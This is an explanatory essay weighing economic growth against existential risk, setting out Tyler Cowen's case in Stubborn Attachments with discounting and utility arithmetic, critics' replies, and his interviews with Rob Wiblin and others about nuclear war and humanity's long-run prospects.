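# Economic growth or catastrophic risk: which should come first, and what Tyler Cowen argues

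## What does it mean to set growth against catastrophic risk?

Economic growth is the yearly rise in what an economy produces per person. In the long run it comes mainly from new ideas, such as better crops, engines, drugs and ways of running a firm. Catastrophic risk is the chance of a global disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The worst such disaster would kill everyone. People who care about future generations disagree over which deserves more attention. Some, including the economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, hold that the best thing this generation can do for later ones is to speed up growth. Others hold that preventing a disaster that ends or cripples civilisation matters more, since no amount of later growth could make up for it.

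Nearly everyone in this dispute wants some growth and some protection against catastrophe. The practical question is where the next million dollars, talented graduate or bit of political capital would do the most good. Someone can believe that governments neglect pandemic defence and still think that the next dollar belongs in basic research, or the reverse. The dispute concerns the medium term, which here means the coming decades to a few centuries. That is long enough for small differences in growth to become enormous, and short enough that people acting now might plausibly affect the outcome.

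Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, faces this choice in its own budget, where money spent on growth is not available for reducing catastrophic risk. It will spend at least $120 million over three years on faster growth, scientific progress and a lower cost of living, according to its *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025). It also funds research on the safety of artificial intelligence, and AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts that funding at $336 million. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the first is a three-year plan and the second is a running total.

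### Compounding, levels and rates

Income per person doubles in about 35 years if it grows by 2% a year, and in about 70 years if it grows by 1%. After a century, it is about 7 times its starting level at 2% growth and 2.7 times at 1%. After two centuries, it is about 52 times its starting level at 2% and 7 times at 1%. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) puts American growth at 2% a year over the past 150 years, and income per person at about 18 times its 1870 level. Growth has lately been a little slower. According to Stanford's business school, the most recent doubling took 40 years, which works out at about 1.75% a year.

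A policy can raise income through a level effect or a rate effect. A level effect, as economists call it, is a one-time gain. If a housing reform makes everyone 10% richer and growth then continues at 2%, people stay 10% richer than they would have been, and the country reaches each future level of income about five years early. A rate effect is a lasting increase in growth. If a reform of science funding raises growth from 2% to 2.5% permanently, the gain passes 10% after about 20 years and reaches 63% after a century and 166% after two.

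So after two decades the two reforms would have produced roughly the same benefit, and an observer could not easily tell which kind had occurred. The strongest claims for growth depend on a reform of the second kind, or a very large one of the first.

### Existential catastrophe and the hazard rate

All this arithmetic assumes that people survive to enjoy the income. An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses nearly the same definition: a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors recovered.

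The hazard rate is the probability, per year or per century, that an existential catastrophe happens if one hasn't happened already. At a constant hazard of 1% a century, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe for the next ten centuries, and the average wait for one is 10,000 years. At 20% a century, that chance falls to 11% and the average wait to 500 years. A large risk can look small as a yearly figure, since 20% a century is only about one chance in 450 each year. A hazard of 1% a year, which Jones uses purely as an illustration, adds up to about one chance in three over 40 years.

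Temporary and lasting changes differ here too. In the 20% case, a safety effort that halves the hazard for this century alone raises the chance of surviving ten centuries from 11% to 12%. An effort that halves it in every century raises the chance to 35%. Many who put risk first do not expect a constant hazard, however. They believe in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the period.

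### Two reasons to discount the future

Government economists usually shrink future benefits before they compare them with present costs. They call this discounting, and they have two quite different reasons for it. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) lays out the parts of the British government's rate, which is 3.5% a year for the first 30 years:

$$r = \delta + L + \mu g = 0.5\% + 1.0\% + (1.0 \times 2.0\%) = 3.5\%$$

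The first term, δ, is pure time preference, which means giving less weight to a person's well-being only because it lies in the future. The last term, μg, is the wealth effect. People will probably be richer later, so an extra pound will benefit them less. Here g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The middle term, L, is an allowance for catastrophic and other system-wide risks.

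Someone can reject pure time preference and still accept the wealth effect. The Treasury separates the two when it discounts health benefits. It uses a rate of 1.5%, which leaves out the wealth effect, because an extra year of life is worth no less to a rich person than to a poor one. The same reasoning applies to extinction. Our descendants will be well off, which is a reason to save less money for them but not to care less about whether they live at all.

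Pure time preference does give such a reason, and even a small rate has drastic effects over long periods. At 0.5% a year, well-being a century from now counts for 61% of its present weight, falling to 8% after five centuries and less than 1% after a thousand years. CETEx, a research centre, recommends a rate of zero, arguing that any higher rate favours the present generation in a way that is hard to justify morally. Cowen also argues that well-being should not count for less merely because it comes later, so he agrees on this point with most people who put survival first. The Treasury keeps its 0.5% but asks for a second calculation at zero when a project runs beyond 50 years. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, proposes keeping the 0.5% and dropping the second calculation. Departments would instead show the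 undiscounted benefits year by year, so that fairness between generations is discussed separately.

Freeman and Groom point out that the Treasury's L, under current guidance, mixes existential risk with individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified quantities, so it would be a mistake to read it as an official estimate of the hazard rate. If humanity faced a 1% chance of extinction every year, it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. Freeman and Groom would keep the 1% for most projects but justify it as a premium for benefits that tend to rise and fall with the wider economy. Pandemic preparedness and similar projects pay off most when things go badly, so they would discount these at 1.5% instead of their proposed standard rate of 3%. A benefit 30 years away would then count for about 50% more than it would at 3%.

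They also recommend direct welfare analysis, rather than any standard rate, for the largest "transformational" projects, partly because these may change the growth rate. The dispute between growth and safety is largely about such changes. The Treasury's formula cannot settle it with any inputs, because the formula takes the growth rate as given.

### How much is more income worth?

The Treasury's μ is also called risk aversion, or gamma. If a person's second $50,000 does less for her than her first, she will refuse an even bet that would either double her $50,000 or wipe it out. The faster the benefit of extra money falls, the better the odds she will demand. Freeman and Groom recommend a μ of 1.25, at which an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income.

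Jones writes the well-being that a person gets from a year of life, u, as

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \ln c \quad (\gamma = 1), \qquad u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma \neq 1)$$

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's and being dead counts as zero. The constant ū fixes how good life is compared with death. Jones sets it from American figures: a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. Well-being today therefore comes out at 6 whatever gamma is. What happens as people get richer depends heavily on gamma.

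| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Well-being if gamma = 1 | Well-being if gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7.39 | 6.75 |
| 8 | 8.08 | 6.88 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | Approaches 7 |

With gamma at 1, which economists call log utility, each doubling adds the same 0.69. With gamma at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the total can never pass 7. Unlimited growth would then add only one more unit, while death would take away six. A person whose gamma is 1 could reasonably accept much more danger for the sake of growth than a person whose gamma is 2.

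*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses values of gamma from 0.7 to 2 and describes that range as comfortably covering the reasonable estimates. Freeman and Groom think a value between 1 and 1.5 is most likely for Britain. Any value above 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling may be far above the current level. With a gamma of 1.25, Jones's formula gives a ceiling of 10. Consumption would have to rise sixteenfold to close half the gap between 6 and 10, which takes about 140 years at 2% growth. So if gamma is only slightly above 1, growth can still bring large benefits over the medium term.

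Agreeing on gamma would not settle the argument either, because the result also depends on the value assigned to a year of healthy life. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also uses log utility, but it sets that value at 2, while Jones sets it at 6. Doubling the value of a year of life takes a roughly sevenfold rise in income if it starts at 2, and a rise of about 400-fold if it starts at 6. Growth therefore looks far better relative to lost lives when the starting value is 2.

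### The two camps

Progress studies got its name in July 2019, when Cowen and Patrick Collison of the software company Stripe published an article in *The Atlantic*. The article defines progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries (excerpted on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, in *We need a new science of progress*, 2019). Collison and Cowen wanted a field that would try to speed up these advances. They call it "closer to medicine than biology" because it aims to treat as well as to understand (quoted in New Savanna's *A call for progress studies*, 2019). The article annoyed many academics, who pointed to the vast amount of existing work (Coyle, 2019). Cowen had already replied to that complaint on his blog, saying that the article discusses its forerunners in at least nine paragraphs.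 A movement followed. Collison lists the magazine *Works in Progress* among the early results, and the Roots of Progress Institute, which grew out of Jason Crawford's blog, held its second annual conference in 2025 (Crawford, *2025 in review*, 2025).

The other camp works on existential risk, usually from the standpoint of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The camp's central worry is that technological progress has so far raised the risk of existential catastrophe, above all through nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace this worry to the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan, among others. Many people in this camp belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, often with explicit numbers, how a given amount of money or effort can do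 the most good.

In a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (XR means existential risk), Crawford tried to find the root of the disagreement. He pictures humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Both camps think the trip is good and that faster would be better as long as the car does not crash. The existential-risk camp wants better steering before anyone accelerates, and perhaps wants to slow down. The progress camp thinks the car is already losing speed, so it prioritizes acceleration over steering.

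Crawford had suspected that many effective altruists regard progress itself as harmful. Most people who replied denied it. One argued that only a small part of any general economic expansion goes into the most dangerous technologies or defences against them, so money aimed directly at AI and biological risk has much more leverage. This commenter thought such work did more good per unit of effort even for people now alive, so the case for it does not depend on caring about the distant future. Crawford was happy to support AI safety research and stricter biosafety in laboratories, but he regarded a failure to maintain progress as itself a global catastrophic risk. He wondered whether the two sides differed only over which cause should take priority and which was more neglected, but he didn't think that fully explained the disagreement.

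A later exchange between Clara Collier and Jason Crawford, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, supports his view. They agree that both movements treat technology as the main force shaping human life. But Crawford sees progress as fragile. For most of history, bursts of invention soon died out, and he believes effective altruists wrongly think the present one is almost unstoppable. He also says his own side tends to refuse to put probabilities on questions with too many unknowns, including the chance of an AI catastrophe. Collier replies that forecasting is not hopeless for technologies that already exist, and that most of the remaining disagreement is about where to put limited resources.

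Perhaps the most useful answer to Crawford's 2021 post came from a commenter who asked what kind of journey the car was on. Tourists on a short holiday have good reason to hurry, but a family moving to a new country for good cares far more about arriving at all than about arriving early. The commenter had yet to hear a satisfying account of why growth is so urgent from anyone who accepts that existential risk runs to whole percentage points and that future well-being counts in full. The commenter suggested several possible reasons. Dedicated effort might barely reduce the risk. Humanity might be almost certain to die out within a thousand years or so whatever anyone does, so that only the nearer centuries are worth improving. Or a temporary stagnation might become permanent, which would make slow growth itself an existential risk.

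## Why does Tyler Cowen put economic growth first?

Cowen has given the fullest answer to the commenter who asked why growth is so urgent if future well-being counts in full. He worked for about 20 years on *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), a short book named after two commitments, sustainable economic growth and human rights. He restated its case in an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, *The Case for the Longer Term*. He also defended it against Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers charity, in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*. The argument has four premises:

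1. A person's well-being matters equally whenever she lives.
2. Growth compounds, so a small lasting difference in the growth rate becomes a very large difference in wealth.
3. A much richer society is better for nearly everyone, on nearly any plausible view of what makes life good.
4. The gains from growth last for a long time.

Cowen concludes that societies should maximise their rate of sustainable growth, as long as they respect basic human rights. He defends all four premises but considers the fourth the most likely to be wrong.

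### Does well-being count for less later on?

Cowen's case against discounting goes back to "Against the Social Discount Rate", a 1992 paper he wrote with the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1981) had already attacked discounting in his work on energy policy, because it gives the present generation an excuse not to make sacrifices for later ones. Cowen and Parfit argue that none of the usual reasons for discounting is really about time. Distant benefits are often less certain, for example, but planners should allow for that uncertainty directly. The wealth effect likewise depends on how rich people are, not on when they live. Another argument is that a democratic government should care less about the future if most voters do. According to Healthcare Economist, Cowen and Parfit reply that this is not a moral argument, because future generations are the ones who would lose.

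Cowen also argues against discounting future well-being with a thought experiment based on relativity. Astronauts leave Earth at close to the speed of light and return in the distant future, though little time has passed for them. If well-being counts for less the later it comes, we should take less care of the astronauts' lives the faster we send them. Counting the astronauts' own years instead of Earth's would avoid this, but then their well-being on the day they landed would matter more than that of the people who came to meet them. The philosopher Agnes Callard, who reviewed the book for Cato Unbound, thinks the example reads as half a joke and that the argument really rests on a simpler comparison, that distance in time should make no more moral difference than distance in space.

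Another of Cowen's examples is less convincing. He says that at a discount rate of 5% or 7%, a nickel today can be worth more than the survival of the world hundreds of years from now. The arithmetic is about right, since five cents grows to $100 trillion in roughly 520 years at 7%. But these look like rates of return on money, and Cowen accepts discounting for financial flows. The Treasury's 0.5% rate for pure time preference doesn't produce such an absurd result over the same period.

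Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, offers a more serious challenge. He accepts that moral philosophers broadly favour a rate of zero, but suggests they have overlooked partiality. A parent may care more about her own child than about a stranger's without thinking the stranger's child is worth less. Perhaps a generation may likewise favour itself and its near successors. Cowen could concede some of this. He says the rate need not always be exactly zero, as long as the chance to bring about a much better future carries decisive weight.

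### The Crusonia plant

Cowen illustrates growth with the "Crusonia plant", an idea from the University of Chicago economist Frank Knight. It is an imaginary crop that keeps growing on its own, so each harvest is larger than the last. Anyone who cares about the future should choose it over a prettier plant that dies after a month. Cowen thinks a well-run modern economy is the closest real equivalent, because people build on earlier ideas and most ideas don't disappear.

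If two economies start level and their growth rates differ by Δ, then after T years the richer one will be ahead by a factor of about

$$e^{\Delta T}$$

In his Cato Unbound essay, Cowen says that if the United States had grown one percentage point less per year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the same standard of living as Mexicans. Here ΔT is 0.01 × 120, or 1.2, so income would have been lower by a factor of 3.3, or about 30% of its actual level. He adds that if a country raises its growth rate by two percentage points, its income after 55.5 years will be three times what it would otherwise have been.

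Cowen goes too far in the Wiblin interview, where he says that everyone would now live in extreme poverty if growth over the past thousand years had been a percentage point lower. A point less every year for a thousand years would divide income by about 21,000, leaving an American who now consumes $40,000 a year with about $2 a year. Eli Dourado, a technology entrepreneur who also reviewed the book for Cato Unbound, points out that for most of history living standards hardly changed from one century to the next. Rapid growth has been compounding for only about 250 years, which is a short record for Cowen's Crusonia plant.

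### What should grow?

Cowen proposes maximising "Wealth Plus" rather than gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of what an economy produces. sive.rs' reading notes on his book *Stubborn Attachments* describe Wealth Plus as the total value produced over a certain period. It includes everything in GDP as well as leisure time, household production such as unpaid cooking and childcare, and environmental amenities such as clean air.

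Reviewers complained that Cowen never defines Wealth Plus precisely. The magazine *Comment* objected that he keeps adding new attributes to it. Saverocity's *Book Review Stubborn Attachments Growth and Welfare* points out that the weights can decide the result. Suppose that GDP grows by 2% a year while environmental amenities shrink by 1%. With equal weights, Wealth Plus grows by about 0.5% a year. If the environment gets three-quarters of the weight, Wealth Plus shrinks by about 0.25%. Two people can therefore both want to maximise Wealth Plus and still disagree about whether a country is progressing, so much of the moral argument becomes an argument about the weights. The weights matter less for Cowen's largest comparisons, because Denmark scores higher than Burkina Faso on almost any weighting, but they matter a great deal for choices between growth and conservation.

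Cowen also argues that growth must be sustainable, so he wants politics to focus on three questions: how to raise the growth rate, how to make civilisation more stable, and how to deal with environmental problems. *Book notes*, a reader's summary of an earlier draft, describes the first as broadly libertarian, the second as conservative and the third as left-wing. Stability includes avoiding extinction, and Dourado pressed Cowen on how much growth he would give up for it.

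### Winners and losers

Almost every policy makes somebody worse off, and economists have no agreed way to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Cowen therefore starts with a case in which the judgement is easy. Life in Denmark today is better for virtually everyone than life in Burkina Faso, or in the Denmark of 1930, and people show that they agree by where they try to migrate. Cowen reasons that if the much richer society is clearly better, we can endorse the choices that lead to it, which are those that raise the rate of sustainable growth.

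The judgement is easy only because the gap is so large. A reform that makes a country 3% richer but closes a town's main employer is a hard case. Cowen's method can settle it only if the reform is part of a process that will eventually make nearly everyone several times richer, so his argument depends heavily on how long gains last.

Cowen argues that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country. Some people doubt that wealth brings much happiness, at least across countries, but he replies that surveys across countries mislead because people adjust their language to what they expect. Kenyans, for example, report being fairly satisfied with their health care, but that doesn't mean it is good. Surveys also leave out the dead, many of whom would have lived longer in a richer country.

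In the same issue of Cato Unbound, Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College asked a harder question. Our grandchildren will be much richer than we are even if growth is mediocre, so why make them richer still when the money could go to community colleges or higher minimum wages now? Kim's point is strongest if gamma is above 1, because extra income then soon adds very little to well-being. Cowen concedes that a utilitarian has only modest reasons to want more wealth beyond a certain level of comfort. But he replies that he is a pluralist who also values creativity, discovery, beauty and kinder workplaces for their own sake, and he thinks a richer society has more of all of these. So the case for putting growth first in countries that are already rich depends on pluralism far more than you would guess from the slogan about compounding. Cowen also told Kim that good spending on education should raise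 growth, which makes the conflict smaller than Kim believed.

The claim that nearly everyone gains from growth does not hold for animals. Cowen himself acknowledges that growth may be bad for the animal kingdom as a whole, given human encroachment and the tortures of factory farming. He told Wiblin that no theory could determine whether a billion more bees would be worth one person's continuing migraines, and in his essay he takes some consolation that other philosophers haven't solved the problem either. That is a fair defence of his book against rival books. But if the suffering of farmed animals counts for much, growth has an enormous number of losers, and Cowen has no method for weighing their losses.

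### Acting without knowing the consequences

Nearly all the consequences of an act are unknowable, which is a problem for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. For example, a driver who stops at a red light slightly alters the timing of other people's days, and eventually changes which children they conceive, one of whom might become a Hitler. Cowen answers that a large enough goal will stand out above this "froth" of accidental effects. If a policy will probably make the future much richer, and its accidental effects are as likely to be good as bad, those effects cancel out in expected value, leaving the expected gain from growth.

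Cowen also uses uncertainty to argue for respecting human rights. Officials might claim that detaining up to a million people in north-west China will bring stability and growth. Cowen compares that promised growth to a lottery ticket, and says it is easier to respect people's rights when the benefit of violating them is so doubtful. Wiblin objected that the consequences of respecting rights are just as uncertain, so uncertainty can't support either side, and I think he is right.

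Cowen's better defence is that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, though he admits that the book does not work out which acts.

The answer about "froth" works only if someone can tell which policies raise growth. Cowen thinks economists understand fairly well what damages growth but much less well what speeds it up. He would back a policy with a 2% chance of being the best one if every alternative had a 1% chance, but he wouldn't be dogmatic about it. For the distant future he mainly recommends good institutions, which should help in many different circumstances.

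### Can policy change the growth rate?

The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, likes Cowen's moral reasoning but doubts that it leads to many usable policies. Cutting the top rate of income tax from 40% to 25% might make an economy more efficient, but in a standard model this would raise only the level of output, not its long-run growth rate. Cowen's most dramatic figures all come from changes in the growth rate.

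A level effect, meaning a one-off rise in income, can still be valuable if it lasts. In Jones's formula with gamma set to 1, a permanent 10% rise in income adds about 0.095 to each person's yearly well-being, which is 6 today. Over 400 years without discounting, that gain equals about six extra years of life at today's well-being per head of a steady population. Permanently raising the growth rate by half a percentage point adds the equivalent of about 65 years. On Cowen's premises, a one-off gain is therefore worth having, but it is far less likely to outweigh everything else.

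Smith allows one exception, for models associated with the economist Paul Romer. In these models, higher output pays for more research, which produces more ideas and raises output further, so even a small push can compound. Smith doubts that this explains the Industrial Revolution, and he asks what an official in fifteenth-century China should have done to start one, which isn't obvious even with hindsight. He concludes that the risk of choosing the wrong policy acts as a sort of discount rate, and that the book makes a better case for basic research and green technology than for free markets.

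Kenworthy's *Economic growth* provides some support for Smith's doubts. Kenworthy plots income per person over time and finds that a single, constant growth rate since 1870 fits many countries, even though taxes, regulation and welfare states changed enormously over that period. These policies may have affected growth and happened to offset one another, but the charts give little reason to expect an ordinary reform to raise the growth rate permanently.

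Robin Hanson, an economist who has known Cowen for 20 years, makes a different complaint in *Stubborn Attachments*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias. He agrees with Cowen's main claims and believes that we know many ways to promote long-run growth. But he says most of them have substantial downsides, and he accuses Cowen of avoiding the subject. His list includes ending taxes on bequests, subsidising innovation, giving members of Congress terms of perhaps 20 years, letting investment funds reinvest their returns until they own most of the world's assets, and even letting people sell themselves into slavery. Cowen replied on Twitter that he had already publicly endorsed much of the list, though not presidents for life, and that he wanted readers to stop obsessing over particular policies.

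Dourado was more specific. He would allow denser building in productive cities, admit many more immigrants, relax safety rules for new technologies and pay for much more basic research. Denser building and immigration seem mainly to raise the level of output, possibly by a lot, rather than its growth rate. Research is the most likely of the four to raise the growth rate, which brings his position close to Smith's.

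### Does the argument change anything?

Callard thinks Cowen starts from a radical premise and arrives at the status quo. He wants people to give full weight to everyone who will ever live, and then tells them to work hard, be loyal to their families and preserve their institutions. She suspects that he is trying to escape the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would rescue a drowning child should also give up luxuries to save children far away. If people distant in time count as well, investing in growth can do more good than giving to today's poor, and ordinary economic life looks virtuous.

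Cowen replied that he is more radical than Callard realises, because he wants governments to spend much less on the elderly and much more on the young. Callard reread the passage and found that it doesn't depend on growth. In it, Cowen compares people to houses. Nobody should pay $1 million to repair a house that would cost $500,000 to rebuild, and he suggests that the cost of replacing a life should have some effect on how much we spend to save one. Callard answers that one person cannot replace another. She adds that a secure old age might encourage people to take more risks and so increase growth, a possibility Cowen does not examine. When he insisted that governments must compare lives somehow, she replied that they could instead ask how much care they owe each person.

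Callard wins this exchange, but Cowen could have made a stronger argument. *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (Eden 2023) shows that under standard assumptions, how to treat different age groups and how much to discount future generations are the same question, so caring more about the future means caring less about the elderly. Cowen's first premise therefore already supports his policy, and he doesn't need to put a price on replacing anyone.

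### How long do the gains last?

Cowen's evidence that gains in income persist is that places that prospered centuries ago tend to prosper now. He mentions a paper in which a region's success in the year 500 helps predict its success today. But a region might have done well in both periods because of its harbours or soil, so this doesn't prove that a gain in income sustains itself.

Latin America is more informative, because its countries could copy technology from richer ones. Since 1870 its eight major economies have grown about as fast as the United States, according to *Structures Endowments and Institutions in the Economic History of Latin America*, so on the whole they have not caught up. An early lead can evidently last more than a century. If Mexico was typical, it was poorer than the United States in 1990 mainly because it was already poorer in 1870. Conversable Economist's *Latin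 America a Lost Century for Catch Up Growth* (2025) reports one explanation, that the region has been slow to take up new technologies. Chile was a leader in copper mining in the late nineteenth century, but by the early twentieth almost all new mining techniques came from elsewhere. Mexico did have a long boom, which the economist Felipe Meza puts at 3.6% growth a year per working-age person from 1950 to 1981, but then growth suddenly stopped.

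Other followers have done much better. Kenworthy finds that growth sped up after the Second World War in Ireland, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Portugal and Spain. Much of this was probably catching up, and the benefit of catching up early fades if a country would have got there later anyway. If a reform makes a country 50% richer than it would otherwise have been, and this advantage shrinks by 2% a year, the country will be about 22% richer after 35 years and only 5% or 6% richer after a century. South Korea's rise has greatly improved South Koreans' lives, but it may make little difference to how people live in the year 3000. Cowen's argument is stronger for new ideas in the leading economies, because everyone else can eventually use those ideas. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that faster progress may also bring the end of humanity closer.

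All of this assumes that civilisation keeps going. According to the notes at sive.rs, the book reports that 60 past civilisations lasted about 403 years on average. If collapse is equally likely every year, that average implies only about an 8% chance of lasting a thousand years. Ideas can outlive the civilisation that produced them, so some of the gains could survive. Still, Cowen told Wiblin there is "a pretty good chance" that history is cyclical and that he is wrong.

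Cowen replies that progress would dominate the calculation even if the probability of decline were 37%, because so much more is at stake if progress continues. That seems right for a 37% chance of decline, but he admits that if the chance of lasting progress were only 1%, he would be offering a new version of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. Hanson thinks that policy based on such a small chance would almost certainly look like a huge mistake later.

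## Where does Cowen place the risk of extinction?

Cowen has come to expect that civilisation as we know it will end within a thousand years or so, probably through war. He spends little of *Stubborn Attachments* on catastrophe, but he wants more people to work on preventing it. He still puts growth first, partly because he doubts that humanity has a very long future to protect.

In his 2018 interview with Wiblin, Cowen explained why the book says so little about existential risk. Earlier drafts had "much, much more" on it, which he spent years cutting. The American judge Richard Posner had published a book on the subject, and effective altruists then wrote about it too. Cowen endorses most of their work and never repudiated his own, but he thought people underestimated growth more. He also wanted to offer an attractive future instead of a warning because, he says, frightened voters tend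 to go into denial. He kept a passage in which he calls for a "tightrope act" between progress and stability and says the end of the world would be terrible even in the very distant future.

### War, sooner or later

Wiblin asked how many people might live in the future. Cowen said his most likely scenario was about 10 billion people at a time "for centuries, but not lasting for 50,000 years". If people live to 80 on average, there would be about 90 billion lives over seven centuries, 11 times the number of people alive today, and about 6 trillion over 50,000 years.

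Cowen thought humanity was extremely unlikely to die out within a hundred years. Over a thousand years, he saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. By that he meant a collapse into a much poorer and more violent world, perhaps ruled by roving bands, in which some people would survive. In 2018 he left open whether the survivors would ever recover.

Cowen's pessimism comes from adding up small risks. He put the chance of nuclear war in any one year below 1%, and the chance that two countries would fire one nuclear weapon at each other within 30 years at perhaps 5%. If that 5% applied to every 30-year period, the chance of at least one such exchange in a thousand years would be about 82%. Life in most of the world might carry on afterwards, though Cowen says nobody knows. But he expects very destructive weapons to become cheaper and reach more people. He once asked friends how long it would be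 before somebody destroyed a city if anyone could do it by willing it for five minutes. He takes some comfort from how rarely terrorists attempt even the crude attacks already open to them. Still, he expects the yearly risk of extinction to rise over the next century, and he gives no reason to think it will later fall to almost nothing, which is what believers in a time of perils expect.

Settling space might make humanity safer, since a single war would be less likely to kill everyone. Cowen thinks a colony on Mars is likely, but not a populated Martian civilisation, and he doubts people will ever leave the galaxy or perhaps even the solar system. Wiblin objected that nearly all the matter and energy people could use lies outside the galaxy, so even a small chance of reaching it deserves attention. Cowen would vote for the space budget, though he wouldn't count on it succeeding.

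Wiblin then asked about someone choosing between raising growth and preventing a great-power war. Wiblin said he would nearly always recommend preventing war, because far fewer people work on it. Cowen agreed that nuclear weapons are "always the number one issue" and said he definitely recommends such work, but he didn't know what most people could do about them. He was not sure that disarmament was the answer, and he was keen to find good proposals to support through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. He said that almost anyone can help growth and can tell to some extent whether their efforts are working.

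This is reasonable career advice for most people. It is less persuasive for governments and large funders, which can pay for better missile-warning and command systems. Cowen himself would make those improvements "a major priority".

### Can better institutions serve both aims?

In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (January 2019), Cowen answers Dourado's question about how much growth to give up for safety. He says high-quality institutions are the best recipe for both growth and stability, so a wide range of reforms would bring more of each. He accepts that growth and stability will sometimes conflict and that his book offers no solution for those cases. But he thinks the reforms that serve both cover most of the cases that matter in practice.

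The Wiblin interview gives some support for this. Wiblin quoted the biologist E. O. Wilson's remark that humanity combines paleolithic emotions and medieval institutions with godlike technology. Cowen replied that institutions were improving faster than technology. He guessed that new technology supplied "maybe 1 percent" of recent world growth of over 4%, and that most of the rest came from better management and institutions. His examples were China and India, which were mostly using existing technologies.

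But that is catch-up growth, which matters less to Cowen's long-run argument than new ideas do, and some new ideas make new weapons possible. His claim that growth and safety go together is therefore least convincing for growth that comes from new ideas, the kind his argument depends on most.

Another problem is that Cowen mainly fears war between states, and the risk of such a war depends heavily on international institutions. He is gloomy about these: he thinks that the European Union can barely hold together, that the United Nations is in many ways impotent, and that attempts at world government would create conflict. Better courts might make a country richer and more stable at home without making a war over Taiwan any less likely. Cowen can fairly point to the cooperation that dealt with loose nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed. But that was an agreement about weapons, and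 it would have been worth having regardless of its effect on growth.

The two aims also conflicted in Soviet history. Wiblin asked whether people in the 1930s and 1940s should have welcomed rapid Soviet growth under Stalin. Cowen said it was worrying at the time but a huge benefit overall, because the Soviets stopped the Nazis and ordinary people, including his father-in-law, lived better. Wiblin replied that when the Soviet Union got nuclear weapons in 1949, nobody knew whether the standoff would end well. Cowen answered that we don't understand nuclear stability, and that both nuclear attacks happened when only one country had the bomb. He may be right about the outcome, but people in 1949 had to judge the risk before they knew the outcome, and his growth rule would not have helped them do that.

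### Double or nothing

Cowen gave Dourado one clear example of a risk he would refuse. Suppose someone could stake the whole galaxy on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing everything. If the galaxy is worth 1, the expected value of the bet is

$$0.51 \times 2 + 0.49 \times 0 = 1.02$$

A person who maximises expected value would accept every time. After ten rounds the expected value would be 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that anything still existed would be about one in 840. Cowen's advice is "don't do it". He says he does not believe in maximising the expected value of civilisation, and would place "special weight" on the costs of extinction.

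The refusal alone commits him to very little. Anyone who gives losing the galaxy even 5% more weight than gaining a second one would also turn down the bet. We can't infer from it how much growth Cowen would give up for safety, because that depends on the size of the special weight.

Over four centuries, the reform that permanently raises growth by half a percentage point is worth about 65 years of today's well-being. Immediate extinction would destroy about 660 years' worth. If the reform also carried some risk of immediate extinction, someone who maximised expected value would accept a chance of up to 9%. That limit would fall to about 5% if the loss from extinction counted double and about 1% if it counted tenfold, and Cowen could mean any of these three limits.

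Cowen told Wiblin that the word "sustainable" already covers the risk of extinction, because a society whose growth goes to zero has failed, so his rule maximises growth and survival together. But maximising both requires deciding how much of one to give up for the other. Refusing the bet commits Cowen to more caution than comparing expected gains and losses would, but his growth rule doesn't determine how much more.

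His position is also in tension with the rest of his argument, which uses expected value to deal with both accidental effects and the chance of decline. He responds that his arguments apply best to the "cone" of outcomes within current growth trajectories. He later developed this idea by asking about partiality. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)* (2022), he asked MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, whether he would side with invading aliens over humans. In a talk at the University of St Andrews that December, Cowen argued that people can't help siding with lives they recognise as human. He doubted that anyone could calculate the expected value of a galaxy full of uploaded minds.

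That is a coherent reason to ignore the doubled galaxy, and also a reason to ignore the trillions of strange future lives that many longtermists cite when they argue for preventing extinction. But it is not a reason to ignore a nuclear war between existing countries, the danger Cowen takes most seriously.

### Another 700 or 800 years

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Tyler Cowen*, recorded in mid-2020, Dwarkesh Patel asked Cowen about a talk he had given at Stanford. Cowen recalled estimating, off the top of his head and only half seriously, that humanity had "another good 700 or 800 years left". He had almost forgotten the talk, but remembered the figure because he had seen someone repeat it on Twitter.

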